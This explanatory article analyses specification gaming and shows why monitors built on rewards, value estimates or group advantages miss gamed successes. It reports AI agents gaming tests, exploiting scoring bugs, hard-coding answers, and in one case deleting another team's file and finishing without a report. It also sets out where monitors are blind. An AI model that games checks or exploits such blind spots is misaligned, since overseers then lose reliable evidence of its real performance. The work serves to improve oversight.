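# Why monitors based on reward or value estimates miss specification gaming, and what could replace them

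## Scores, goals and the case a monitor has to catch

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective but fails the goal that the objective stands for. It occurs in simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models that write software. This is a problem for the people who run these systems, because they usually check the score first for signs of trouble, and a system that games its objective has a good score.

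Developers use monitors to notice failures. A monitor is a program, or sometimes a person, that examines a record of what an AI system did and flags what looks wrong. Many monitors use the score itself or predictions of it, which works for failures that lower the score. It is harder to find a failure that raises the score, and to work out what to measure instead if the score cannot help.

### Agents, rewards and proxies

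Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as a single race or programming assignment.

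The return of an episode is the total reward the agent collects in it, often with later rewards counting for less. In symbols, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the start and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. Chance may enter through the policy or the surroundings, so the same policy can earn different returns in different episodes. Its expected return, written J(π) for a policy π, is the average over all of them. Training is a search for policies with a higher J. (Some methods also learn to predict the return from each state, and researchers call that prediction a value function.)

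This procedure does not guarantee that the reward measures what the designers want. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. Its owners want a clean house, but cleanliness is hard to quantify, so a human supervisor or a computer program assigns rewards based on the available data. The resulting score is a proxy reward, and the clean house is the true objective. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists the proxies used for modern language models: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code.

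Designers accept proxies mainly because measuring the real goal takes too much time and money. Training requires a score for every attempt, and there may be millions of attempts. A test suite can check a piece of code in seconds, but an experienced engineer might need an hour to decide whether the same code does what the customer wanted. For some goals, nobody has a dependable measurement at all.

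### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, in a fixed environment, together with a set of policies that the agent might adopt. The two are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ is the true reward, moving from π to π′ raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, which means that raising the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return.

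A small change in the true reward can determine whether a proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. A proxy that pays 1 point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 points and cleaning only the kitchen earns 1, although the owner values the first at 2.5 and the second at 3.

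Their general result is that if the agent may choose any policy, including ones that randomise between actions, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, so the return from each reward function increases in a fixed direction across the space of these frequencies. If those directions differ for two reward functions, some change in policy raises the return from one and lowers the return from the other.

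This standard is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A pair can be hackable even if training never produces the harmful change in policy. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The definition also compares policies, whereas a monitor usually has to judge a single episode. A narrower term, "gamed success", is useful for that purpose. It means an episode or output that has a high proxy reward but fails the true objective.

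Suppose two coding agents are scored by a pass-or-fail check. One solves 90% of its tasks honestly and fails the tests on the rest. The other writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers without doing the work. The honest agent averages 0.9 on both the proxy and the true objective. The other averages 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true objective, which meets the definition. But every pass earns the same reward, whichever agent produced it.

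### The boat that lost every race

The best-known case dates from 2016, when Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, the agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It earned a high reward this way but lost every race.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish this sort of error from ordinary noise. Most reinforcement learning methods tolerate a reward that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, since the errors cancel over many trials. The lagoon's reward was too high every time, so more trials did not average the error out. The error was also large, since the true reward in the loop was zero. Everitt and colleagues discuss the boat alongside a hypothetical robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. Some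 researchers reserve the term reward tampering for interference with the machinery that produces the reward, but Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking and the boundary as imprecise. A monitor faces the same difficulty in both cases, because the score is high even though the task has failed.

A stripped-down version of the race makes the arithmetic easy to follow. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and three things can happen.

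- In an honest run, the boat earns 1 point on each of 5 steps and crosses the finish line, which ends the episode. Its return is 5 and its true score is 1.
- In the loop, the boat earns 1 point on every one of the 100 steps and never finishes. Its return is 100 and its true score is 0.
- A stranded boat runs aground and earns nothing. Its return is 0 and its true score is 0.

The honest run and the loop meet the definition because the loop has the higher score (100 against 5) but the honest run does better on the goal (1 against 0). Discounting only narrows the gap in score. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 4.9 for the honest run and about 63 for the loop.

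If a policy enters the loop in a fraction p of its episodes and finishes honestly in the others, its expected proxy return is 5 + 95p and its expected true score is 1 − p. Increasing p raises the proxy return and lowers the true score, so training on the proxy pushes the boat towards never finishing. If the policy instead runs aground in a fraction q of episodes and finishes in the others, its expected proxy return is 5(1 − q) and its expected true score is 1 − q, so both fall as q increases. Training therefore discourages running aground, and a monitor can detect it from the drop in proxy return.

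Language models also game their specifications. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how AI systems reached impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task set-up. When METR's researchers asked the models about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they knew users did not want them, so METR does not attribute the behaviour to misunderstanding.

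### What counts as catching it

Every episode has a proxy score and a true outcome, and the score can be high when the outcome is bad or low when it is good. If we count a return of 5 or more as high, the boat's possible episodes fall into four cells.

| | True objective met | True objective failed |
|---|---|---|
| **High proxy score** | Real success: the honest run (return 5, true score 1) | Gamed success: the loop (return 100, true score 0) |
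| **Low proxy score** | Unrewarded success: a boat that finishes but hits no targets (return 0, true score 1) | Plain failure: the stranded boat (return 0, true score 0) |

The gamed success, in the top right, shares a row with the real success and a column with the plain failure. The proxy score alone distinguishes only the rows, so it can't separate the gamed success from the real one. The loop's return of 100 may look suspicious to someone who knows that a legitimate run returns 5, but a pass-or-fail check hides that difference.

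A monitor takes a record of an episode and either raises an alarm or stays silent. A miss is a failed episode on which it stays silent, and a false alarm is an alarm on an episode in which the agent met the true objective. Plain failures already get low scores, so the error rates that matter for specification gaming come from the top row of the table. They are the share of gamed successes that the monitor misses and the share of real successes on which it raises an alarm. Both rates are needed to judge a monitor, because it could get either one to zero by always raising an alarm or never raising one.

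The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a working example in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its monitor is a language model that reads another model's full sequence of reasoning and actions and labels any cheating. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases. This seems right, since the test examples would also leave out any cheating too subtle for the human readers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants exploits in coding tasks in a way that lets a program reliably detect their use.

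### How often current models game their tasks

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives 20 models ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which each one cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates at the high end of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

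The ranking among the most honest models is uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Uncertainty of that size cannot explain the gap between the most and least honest models.

Gray Swan counts several things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free space in a build cache (a store of compiled software) shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A check on disk usage would have recorded a success because the space was free.

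Other tests give different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating probability of 11% and Grok 78% on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. A third suite, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts such as skipping a verification step. The suites differ in their tasks and in the models they cover, so a rate from one of them poorly predicts how often the same agent will cheat in real use.

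Gray Swan's figure is also a share of all runs. Someone who uses only the outputs that pass a check needs the gamed share, which is the fraction of accepted outputs that are gamed successes. This can be much higher. If 8 runs in 100 pass by gaming the check, 42 pass legitimately and 50 fail, then 8 of the 50 accepted outputs, or 16%, are gamed.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as writing that "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%", because agents meet chances to cheat many times a day. Low rates are also harder to police, because a larger share of a monitor's alarms are false. If a monitor catches every gamed success and raises a false alarm on 5% of real ones, then for 1,000 accepted outputs of which 62.8% are gamed, it raises 628 correct alarms and about 19 false ones. If only 0.8% are gamed, it raises 8 correct alarms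 and about 50 false ones, so roughly six of every seven alarms are false.

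## Monitors that watch the reward

The software that runs an agent usually records the reward for every episode, so a monitor based on reward is easy to build. Most such monitors treat a low reward as a sign of trouble. Some compare the reward with the agent's past rewards, some compare it with a fixed threshold, and others only rank the episodes so that people can read the lowest-scoring ones first.

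### Testing for a fall in reward

Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, consider a trained agent in use. The machine or its surroundings may change, and the operators need to know within tens of episodes, or sooner if the fault is dangerous. The paper's test takes the agent's current rewards and a reference set of episodes from a period when it worked acceptably. It needs no model of the agent or its surroundings.

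The obvious method, comparing the current average reward with the earlier average, wastes information because standard tests assume independent samples from a single distribution. Rewards within an episode depend on one another, and their distribution differs from step to step. In HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose episodes last 1,000 steps, Greenberg and Mannor found correlations between rewards hundreds of steps apart and a variance that changed during the episode. Because whole episodes come much closer to meeting the assumption, they treat an episode of T steps as a single draw of a list of T numbers, with a mean μ₀ and a covariance matrix Σ₀, which records how the rewards at each pair of steps vary together. They estimate both from the reference set.

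The test then asks whether the mean has shifted. Under the null hypothesis it is still μ₀, and under the alternative it has dropped by the same amount at every step. For one episode with rewards X, the test computes

s = 1ᵀΣ₀⁻¹X,

where 1 is a list of ones, and declares a deterioration if s is below a threshold. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects a uniform drop more often.

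Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix gives noisy steps less weight. Suppose an episode has two steps with independent rewards X₁ and X₂, whose variances are 1 and 100. A drop of 1 point at each step lowers the plain sum by 2, which is only a fifth of the sum's standard deviation of about 10. The same drop lowers the weighted statistic, X₁ + X₂/100, by 1.01, which is about one standard deviation of that statistic.

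A monitor that repeats its test many times in every episode will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Greenberg and Mannor control this with a bootstrap, a simulation built by resampling old data. They draw whole episodes at random from the reference set, which preserves the correlations within each episode, and string them together into an artificial record of a healthy agent. They then run all the scheduled tests on that record and note the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed). After many repetitions, they set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of the artificial records would trigger it.

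In three simulated control tasks, false-alarm rates were close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes. When Greenberg and Mannor raised the penalty for forceful movements, their weighted tests detected the deterioration every time, usually within a few episodes. The plain test on the mean failed to detect it in a pendulum task even at three times the original penalty.

### Failure as a return below a threshold

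*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses a simpler test with a fixed success threshold. The robot fails if its return is still below the threshold when the time for the task runs out. In the simplest case, the threshold is 1, and the robot earns its single point only by completing the task.

Agia's monitor, Sentinel, looks for erratic changes in the robot's planned actions and uses a vision-language model (a model that accepts images as well as text) to check whether a video shows progress on the task. It detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks. Sentinel does not read the reward, but the return threshold decides which episodes count as failures in that figure. In one task, a robot can close a box while damaging its lids. Such an episode passes the threshold, so Agia's scoring would count a warning about it as a false alarm.

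Agia met this problem when calibrating the monitor, which learns what normal behaviour looks like from 50 successful episodes of each simulated task. In some episodes, the robot succeeded in an unacceptable way, for example with jittery movements. Agia had to remove these by hand, because leaving them in would have made the monitor less sensitive to the same behaviour later. The return could not be used to find them because all the episodes had succeeded.

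### Reading the lowest scores first

Teams that review episodes by hand can read only a fraction of them, and software often picks which ones they read. Potato's *Signal-Based Triage Queue* describes one such feature in a data-labelling tool. By default, a record that ended in an error gets priority 100, one with negative user feedback gets 80, and one with a score below 0.5 gets 60. Everything else gets 0 and goes to the back of the queue. Datadog's monitoring software offers rules that send low-scoring records to human reviewers, and its example also uses a cut-off of 0.5.

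It makes sense to start with failures because they tend to be more informative than successes. In *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026), three annotators read conversations in which an AI agent handled airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. They marked a conversation as informative if it gave a developer enough evidence to form an idea for improving the agent. In a random sample of 100 conversations, 75.7% of the 37 failures were informative, compared with 41.3% of the 63 successes.

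By the same figures, a team that read only failures would have missed almost half of the informative conversations. Successes supplied 26 of the 54 because they were more common. Some of those 26 may have been examples of good work with no hidden fault, since the annotators also counted strong successes as informative.

### The boat under each rule

The example is a log of 100 episodes from the simplified boat race, with 90 honest runs, 5 loops and 5 stranded boats. The test for a fall needs some variation in its reference data, so the example assumes that the reference episodes are honest runs and that each step's reward includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Steps after the finish have zero reward plus noise. Every step then has the same weight, so the statistic is proportional to the return. The total noise over 100 steps has a standard deviation of 1, so a 5% false-alarm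 rate puts the threshold at a return of about 3.4. The noise can be ignored for the other two rules.

| Episode | Number in log | Return | Test for a fall, one episode at a time | Pass mark of 5 | Place in review queue, lowest return first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranded boat | 5 | 0 | Alarm | Failure | 1st to 5th |
| Honest run | 90 | 5 | Alarm in 5% of cases, by chance | Success | 6th to 95th |
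| Loop | 5 | 100 | No alarm | Success | 96th to 100th |

All three rules flag the stranded boat but miss the loop. The pass mark doesn't distinguish the loop from an honest run. The review queue ranks it as the best run in the log, so a reviewer would have to read 95 other episodes before reaching the first loop. With a pass-or-fail score, the gamed runs would tie with the honest ones and could appear anywhere among them.

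Averaging the returns makes detection harder. If a fraction p of episodes are loops and q are stranded, the expected return is 5 + 95p − 5q, so one loop offsets 19 stranded boats. The average return in this log is 9.5, well above the 5 of an honest policy, so a test for a fall in the average would miss the stranded boats as well.

These monitors are still useful. Greenberg and Mannor's test detects changes in gravity, body mass and other conditions that an agent did not meet in training, and a pass mark finds robots that drop things or stall. A fall in reward can also expose gaming after the fact. If someone repairs the lagoon so that its targets stop reappearing, the looping boat's return collapses and the monitor raises an alarm, although the boat was already failing before the repair.

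The weighted test can raise an alarm while the total reward is rising. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pendulum's pole, the average reward rose in some cases, but the test detected drops at the steps it weighted most. It could catch a gamed run in the same way if the run lost points at one of those steps. It could not catch the boat's loop this way, because the loop earns at least as much as the honest run at every step.

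### Alarms on high scores and sudden gains

The natural fix is to add an alarm for rewards that are too high. Greenberg and Mannor say their method could be modified to detect any change, since an improvement may also mean the agent needs more training. Hotelling's test, one of the older tests they use for comparison, already measures distance from the reference mean in every direction, so it would flag the loop at once.

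A ceiling works well when people know the best legitimate score. Some of the impossibly high scores that METR found would fail this check. But when the score is only pass or fail, a gamed pass can't score higher than an honest one. The alarm then has to be triggered by a sudden jump in the pass rate over many episodes.

Real progress can also produce large gains in score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a language-model system that identifies defects and explains its findings, with a second model judging the explanations. A change to the system's instructions made it adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision of its defect-finding did not change. In *EmbodyAgent*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to control a simulated robot arm. Its success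 rate on 100 test cases rose from 14% to 84% over 64 rounds of training, and this appears to reflect real skill at picking up and placing objects. An alarm set to catch Wahi's gain of 57 percentage points would also have gone off during the robot's gain of 70, unless it depended on how fast the score rose.

A monitor that looks for sudden rises in reward can also miss gaming that spreads slowly. Suppose a coding agent attempts 1,000 tasks a week and honestly passes 50% of them. Each week it also starts to game another 0.5% of the tasks, all of which it would otherwise have failed. The difference between two weekly pass rates has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points from chance alone, so a rise of 0.5 points does not stand out. After a year the pass rate is 76%, and 34% of the accepted outputs are gamed. A comparison with the first week would show a clear rise after about three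 months, but developers would expect some improvement by then anyway. If the agent instead games tasks that it could have solved honestly, the pass rate does not change.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a real case with no sudden jump in reward to reveal the problem. Verma trained a small language model to answer questions by searching for information. The reward gave points for correct answers and for basing answers on the retrieved text, and subtracted points for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. The model could therefore earn points for good search behaviour even when its answer was wrong. By step 1,000 the training score looked healthy at 0.50, but accuracy on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

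The exact size of that fall is uncertain, because Verma reports two evaluations of another version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, that differ by 7.7 percentage points, which is more than the fall itself. Still, the training score gave no reason to stop the run. Verma advises basing such decisions on separately measured accuracy and never on the training score alone. An upward alarm can prompt somebody to investigate, but the investigation needs a measurement other than the reward.

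### A success rate that rose while errors spread

Dai and colleagues' robot run also shows how much information a single total can hide. Their model controls the arm by writing short Python programs. When a program crashes, the model reads the error message before writing the next one. After every round of training, the researchers ran the same 100 test cases and logged the overall success rate and the type of each failure.

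From round 11 to round 20, fewer than 5 of the 100 test episodes were classed as runtime errors. The number then rose sharply and stayed between 63 and 69 from round 24 to round 32, when nearly every failed episode was a runtime error. The success rate still kept rising until round 26. This was possible because the new errors largely replaced other kinds of failure, and the success rate counts all failures the same way.

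The success rate did eventually fall, from 40% to 34%, but a test for falling reward might well have missed it. If we treat the two sets of 100 episodes as independent samples, the difference between them has a standard deviation of almost 7 points from chance alone. The rise in runtime errors, from under 5 to over 60, was large enough to see without a statistical test.

Dai and colleagues trace the spread of errors to a feedback loop. Error messages stayed in the record that the model read at each later turn, and attempts that succeeded after several crashes still earned a high reward. The reward included a penalty of 0.05 for each program that crashed, but the training method weakened it. The method compares 8 attempts at the same task, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose one attempt succeeds after three crashes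 and earns 0.85, while the other seven fail without crashing and earn 0. The successful attempt comes out at about +2.5, the same as if it had earned 1 with no crashes, because the division cancels the difference.

The errors later fell to 14 per 100 by round 64, as the success rate rose to 84%. Dai and colleagues attribute the fall to the penalty combined with limits on episodes with many errors during training. They ran each stage of training only once, so how often such a loop arises is unknown. It is also unclear whether this was specification gaming, since the arm still had to complete its task to count as successful. The case shows that the success rate can rise while a fault affects most episodes, and that a simple count of failure types can reveal the fault several rounds earlier.

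### When the proxy keeps climbing

Earlier work had already shown that a proxy can improve while the real goal suffers, which researchers call overoptimisation. Wahi credits the familiar curve to a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues of reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate an output. As training pushed harder on the reward model's score, the score kept rising, but true quality peaked and then declined.

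A version of the boat race with a pass-or-fail score shows that the proxy may never fall after true success peaks, which makes the peak hard to find. Suppose finishing and looping both count as a pass. The boat first learns to finish, and its pass rate and true success rate both rise from 20% to 80%. It then discovers the lagoon and begins to loop in the races it would have lost, which raises the pass rate to 100%. Finally, it starts to loop in races it could have won, and true success falls from 80% to 0% while the pass rate stays at 100%.

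Wahi's 2026 restatement adds that an imperfect proxy does not always produce this curve. Work that Wahi cites describes conditions under which true quality improves throughout, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. The outcome depends on which outputs the proxy overrates. For example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score still ranks all outputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

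Wahi also points out that an exploit may be present from the beginning, which is a problem for any monitor that compares the present with the past. If the boat was already looping when its operators recorded the reference episodes, a return of 100 would count as normal, and the first run without the exploit would set off the alarm because its return was lower.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when gaming would take over a training run. In *SimHack*, they trained language models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one setting, a model could pass by writing its own test function, and in another it could hard-code the answers to examples shown in the problem. They defined the onset of gaming as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited the loophole. Across 325 training runs, onset varied even between runs with identical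 settings. A model that gamed more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner.

Their simulator, SimHack, represents the model only by the probabilities that an attempt at each programming problem will be correct, gamed or neither. At each simulated step it draws a batch of attempts and updates the probabilities using learned rules. Rewarding a gamed answer to one problem can raise the probability of gaming on others. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 real runs of a small model, then applied it to eight unseen training set-ups for a model with nearly seven times as many parameters.

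The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the target set-up were off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much from run to run. The researchers also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems, which delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. Putting easy problems first tended to make gaming start earlier, possibly because correct answers become rare once only hard problems remain and so compete less with the exploit.

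A forecast like this could tell developers when to start checking a run more closely, at least for loopholes they already know about. They would still need a way to recognise gaming, since SimHack learns from attempts that a detector has already labelled as correct or gamed, partly by running a separate set of tests. The training reward could not have supplied those labels, because a correct solution and a successful exploit both earned the full 3.5 points.

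## Monitors that watch value estimates

A monitor that relies on reward can detect a failure too late. If a robot is rewarded only for opening a door, good and bad attempts have the same reward until they end, and by then the robot's arm may have hit the door frame. A value estimate predicts the return from the current state, so a low estimate can warn of a failure before it happens.

Researchers have built several monitors this way, mostly for robots. Whether such a monitor can catch specification gaming depends on which score the value function learned to predict and whether it learned before or after the agent found the exploit.

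### How a critic learns

The critic is the part of an agent that learns the value function. It keeps an estimate, V(s), of the return from each state s. One way to train it is the Monte Carlo method, which adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state in a finished episode and moves each estimate towards that total. The critic therefore learns nothing from an episode until it ends.

Temporal-difference learning, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits to a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton, updates the estimate after every step. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the update is

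V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error. Its first two terms, r + γV(s′), form a new estimate of the value of s from the reward received and the critic's prediction of later rewards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that this estimate is available immediately, whereas the Monte Carlo total requires the whole episode. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far V(s) moves towards the new estimate.

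*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the error as a measure of surprise and gives the example of a traveller who predicts a 30-minute trip. After 10 minutes, the traveller estimates that 35 minutes remain, so the new total is 45 minutes and the error is 15 minutes. A positive error is bad news here because it means a longer trip. With rewards, a positive error means that the step went better than predicted, and the critic raises its estimate.

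If the policy stays fixed and training goes well, the errors at each state eventually average zero. V(s) then equals the average discounted return that the policy earns from s. But the r in the update is the proxy reward, and the true objective does not appear in the formula.

### Low values and sudden drops

Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, built a monitor for a robot that opens latched doors. The robot had learned by imitating human demonstrations, so it had no critic. The researchers therefore collected about 9,000 attempts by earlier versions of the robot, and people labelled each one a success or a failure. The final moment of an attempt received +1 for a success or −1 for a failure, and earlier moments received the same number discounted towards zero. A neural network learned to predict these values from the robot's camera images. This is Monte Carlo training, since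 each value is set only after the attempt is over.

The robot stops and calls a human operator when V(s) stays at or below −0.15 for 20 consecutive frames (two seconds). Gokmen and colleagues chose both numbers by trying many combinations on labelled attempts. On more than 2,000 real attempts, the monitor caught 81% of failures, and 86% of its calls for help were justified. A more sensitive setting caught 97% of failures, but with 57% false positives.

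*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) uses a similar quantity to decide when a robot needs human help. Its critic estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach a set of goal states, and the risk is 1 minus that estimate. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a trigger that detects when a robot in training has stalled in a low-value region, for example during a failed attempt to insert a part, and hands control to a recovery policy.

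Other monitors compare the value with its own recent history. In *Ego-Pose Estimation and Forecasting as Real-Time PD Control*, Yuan and Kitani (2019) reconstructed a person's movements from head-mounted camera video by making a simulated humanoid act them out. Unfamiliar video could make the humanoid fall over, and its poses were useless until the program reset it. The critic, which estimates the value, had learned from a reward for matching motion-capture recordings of the same movements. New video has no such recording, so the program can't compute the reward, but it can still compute the value.

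With a discount factor of 0.95 and an average reward of r̄ per step, a stable humanoid has a value of about r̄/(1 − 0.95), or 20r̄. Yuan and Kitani found that the value stayed close to this level until the humanoid began to fall, then dropped sharply. Their program keeps a running average of the value and resets the humanoid when the current value is below 0.6 of that average. In a test on people who were not in the training data, this rule reduced the average pose error slightly, from 1.206 to 1.183. The humanoid needed only four resets in that test, so there was little to improve.

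*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) instead measures how far the value has dropped from its peak in a preceding window of frames, and tests whether the largest drops fall near moments when a robot made a mistake and had to retry.

### Persistent prediction errors

The temporal-difference error can also serve as the alarm signal. *DeepADMR* (Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues, 2023) used it to monitor agents that route data through a mobile radio network, where devices pass packets to one another without fixed infrastructure. Each agent chooses whether to send a packet to one neighbour or broadcast it. The reward depends on the acknowledgements that come back, with a bonus for delivery to the final destination. The researchers trained the agents and their critic on simulated networks of 12 devices with no jamming.

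The critic's errors may be nonzero even in normal operation, so the researchers first recorded a set of normal errors. In use, the monitor measures how far each new error lies from its nearest neighbours in that set and converts the distance to a p-value. If the p-value is below a cut-off, the monitor adds the natural logarithm of the ratio of the cut-off to the p-value to a running total. With a cut-off of 0.05, for example, an error with a p-value of 0.01 adds about 1.6. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold, which takes either repeated outliers or a single extreme one.

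Yahja and colleagues tested the monitor with a jammer that blocked acknowledgements and with a network of 50 devices. The errors shifted persistently in both cases. Because the monitor measures distance from normal errors, an unusually good outcome can also trigger it. It might therefore catch an exploit that an alarm for low values would miss, unless the critic has already learned to predict the exploit's reward.

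### Success labels and proxy rewards

The monitors differ in what their critics learned to predict. Gokmen and colleagues trained theirs on human labels. If a person had marked the boat's race as a failure because it circled in the lagoon, a critic trained on that label would give the lagoon a negative value, and the monitor would raise an alarm no matter how many points the boat collected. The label is independent of the proxy reward, because two runs that earn the same reward can get different labels.

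Some newer robot systems also train their critics this way. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a robot-control model whose critic learns from one label per episode, success or failure. The reward derived from this label is −1 for every step except the last, where it is 0 for a success and a large penalty for a failure. In a successful episode, the value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. Circling for points would not help a boat under this scheme, because every extra step lowers its return.

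Success labels also have gaps. If the label in Agia's box-closing task recorded only whether the box ended up closed, the critic would learn to assign high values even when the lid was damaged. A critic's estimate may also be poor for an exploit unlike anything in its training data, because it is extrapolated from other states.

Yuan and Kitani's critic and the radio network's critic both learned from the reward that trained the policy. If a routing agent found a way to collect acknowledgements without delivering useful data, its critic would learn to give those states a high value. A threshold on that value would then flag routing that delivered useful data before it flagged the exploit.

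### How the loop becomes normal

The simplified boat race shows how quickly this can happen. Let γ be 0.9, and treat the whole loop as one state that pays 1 point per step and leads back to itself. An honest run, which earns 1 point on each of 5 steps, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 4.1. The loop is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. (The race's limit of 100 steps changes this by less than 0.001, so we can ignore it.)

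Suppose the critic has so far learned only from honest runs and first values the loop at 4. On the first visit the temporal-difference error is

1 + 0.9 × 4 − 4 = +0.6.

The positive error means the outcome was better than predicted, so the critic raises its estimate. With a step size of 0.5, the value rises by half the error, to 4.3, and the next error is 1 + 0.9 × 4.3 − 4.3 = 0.57. Each update multiplies the error by 1 − α(1 − γ), which here is 0.95.

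| Visits completed | Value of the loop | Error on the next visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | +0.60 |
| 1 | 4.30 | +0.57 |
| 10 | 6.41 | +0.36 |
| 45 | 9.40 | +0.06 |
| 100 | 9.96 | +0.004 |

After 45 visits, the error is about a tenth of its original size. If the critic updates at every step, this happens before the first looping episode is half over. With a smaller step size of 0.1, the same decline takes about 229 visits, or a little over two episodes. A neural network's errors would decline less smoothly, because updating the value of one state also changes the values of others, but training still pushes the errors towards zero.

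A threshold on low values never raises an alarm during the loop, since the loop's value starts near that of an honest run and only rises. Yuan and Kitani's rule does worse, because it flags an honest run just before the boat finishes. The value in that run falls from 4.1 to 3.4, 2.7, 1.9 and finally 1.0 as the boat runs out of targets, and the last value is below 0.6 times the running average. The rule suits tasks with a steady reward, such as keeping a humanoid balanced, but the boat earns nothing for crossing the finish line.

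Once the critic has learned the loop's value, honest runs also produce the largest negative prediction errors. Suppose a channel gives no points and leads either to the lagoon or to the honest course. If the boat nearly always enters the lagoon, the channel's value is about 0.9 × 10 = 9. On a rare run that takes the honest course, the error is 0.9 × 4.1 − 9, or about −5.3. This is nearly nine times as large as the original error from finding the loop, and it is negative, which usually signals trouble.

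Logging more of the critic's internal quantities would not solve the problem, because they all derive from the same reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for training with pass-or-fail checks.

### Groups in place of a critic

Many language models are now trained without a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of a group of attempts. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is the same group scoring that weakened the crash penalty in Dai and colleagues' robot run.

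Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Like the temporal-difference error, the advantage measures how much a reward differs from a reference level, so it also shrinks as gaming becomes more common.

For example, if a model makes a group of 8 attempts at a programming problem it can't solve honestly, an attempt that games the tests earns a reward of 1 and any other attempt earns 0.

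| Attempts that game the tests | Advantage of each gamed attempt | Advantage of each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.5 | −0.35 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.35 | −2.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | (none) |

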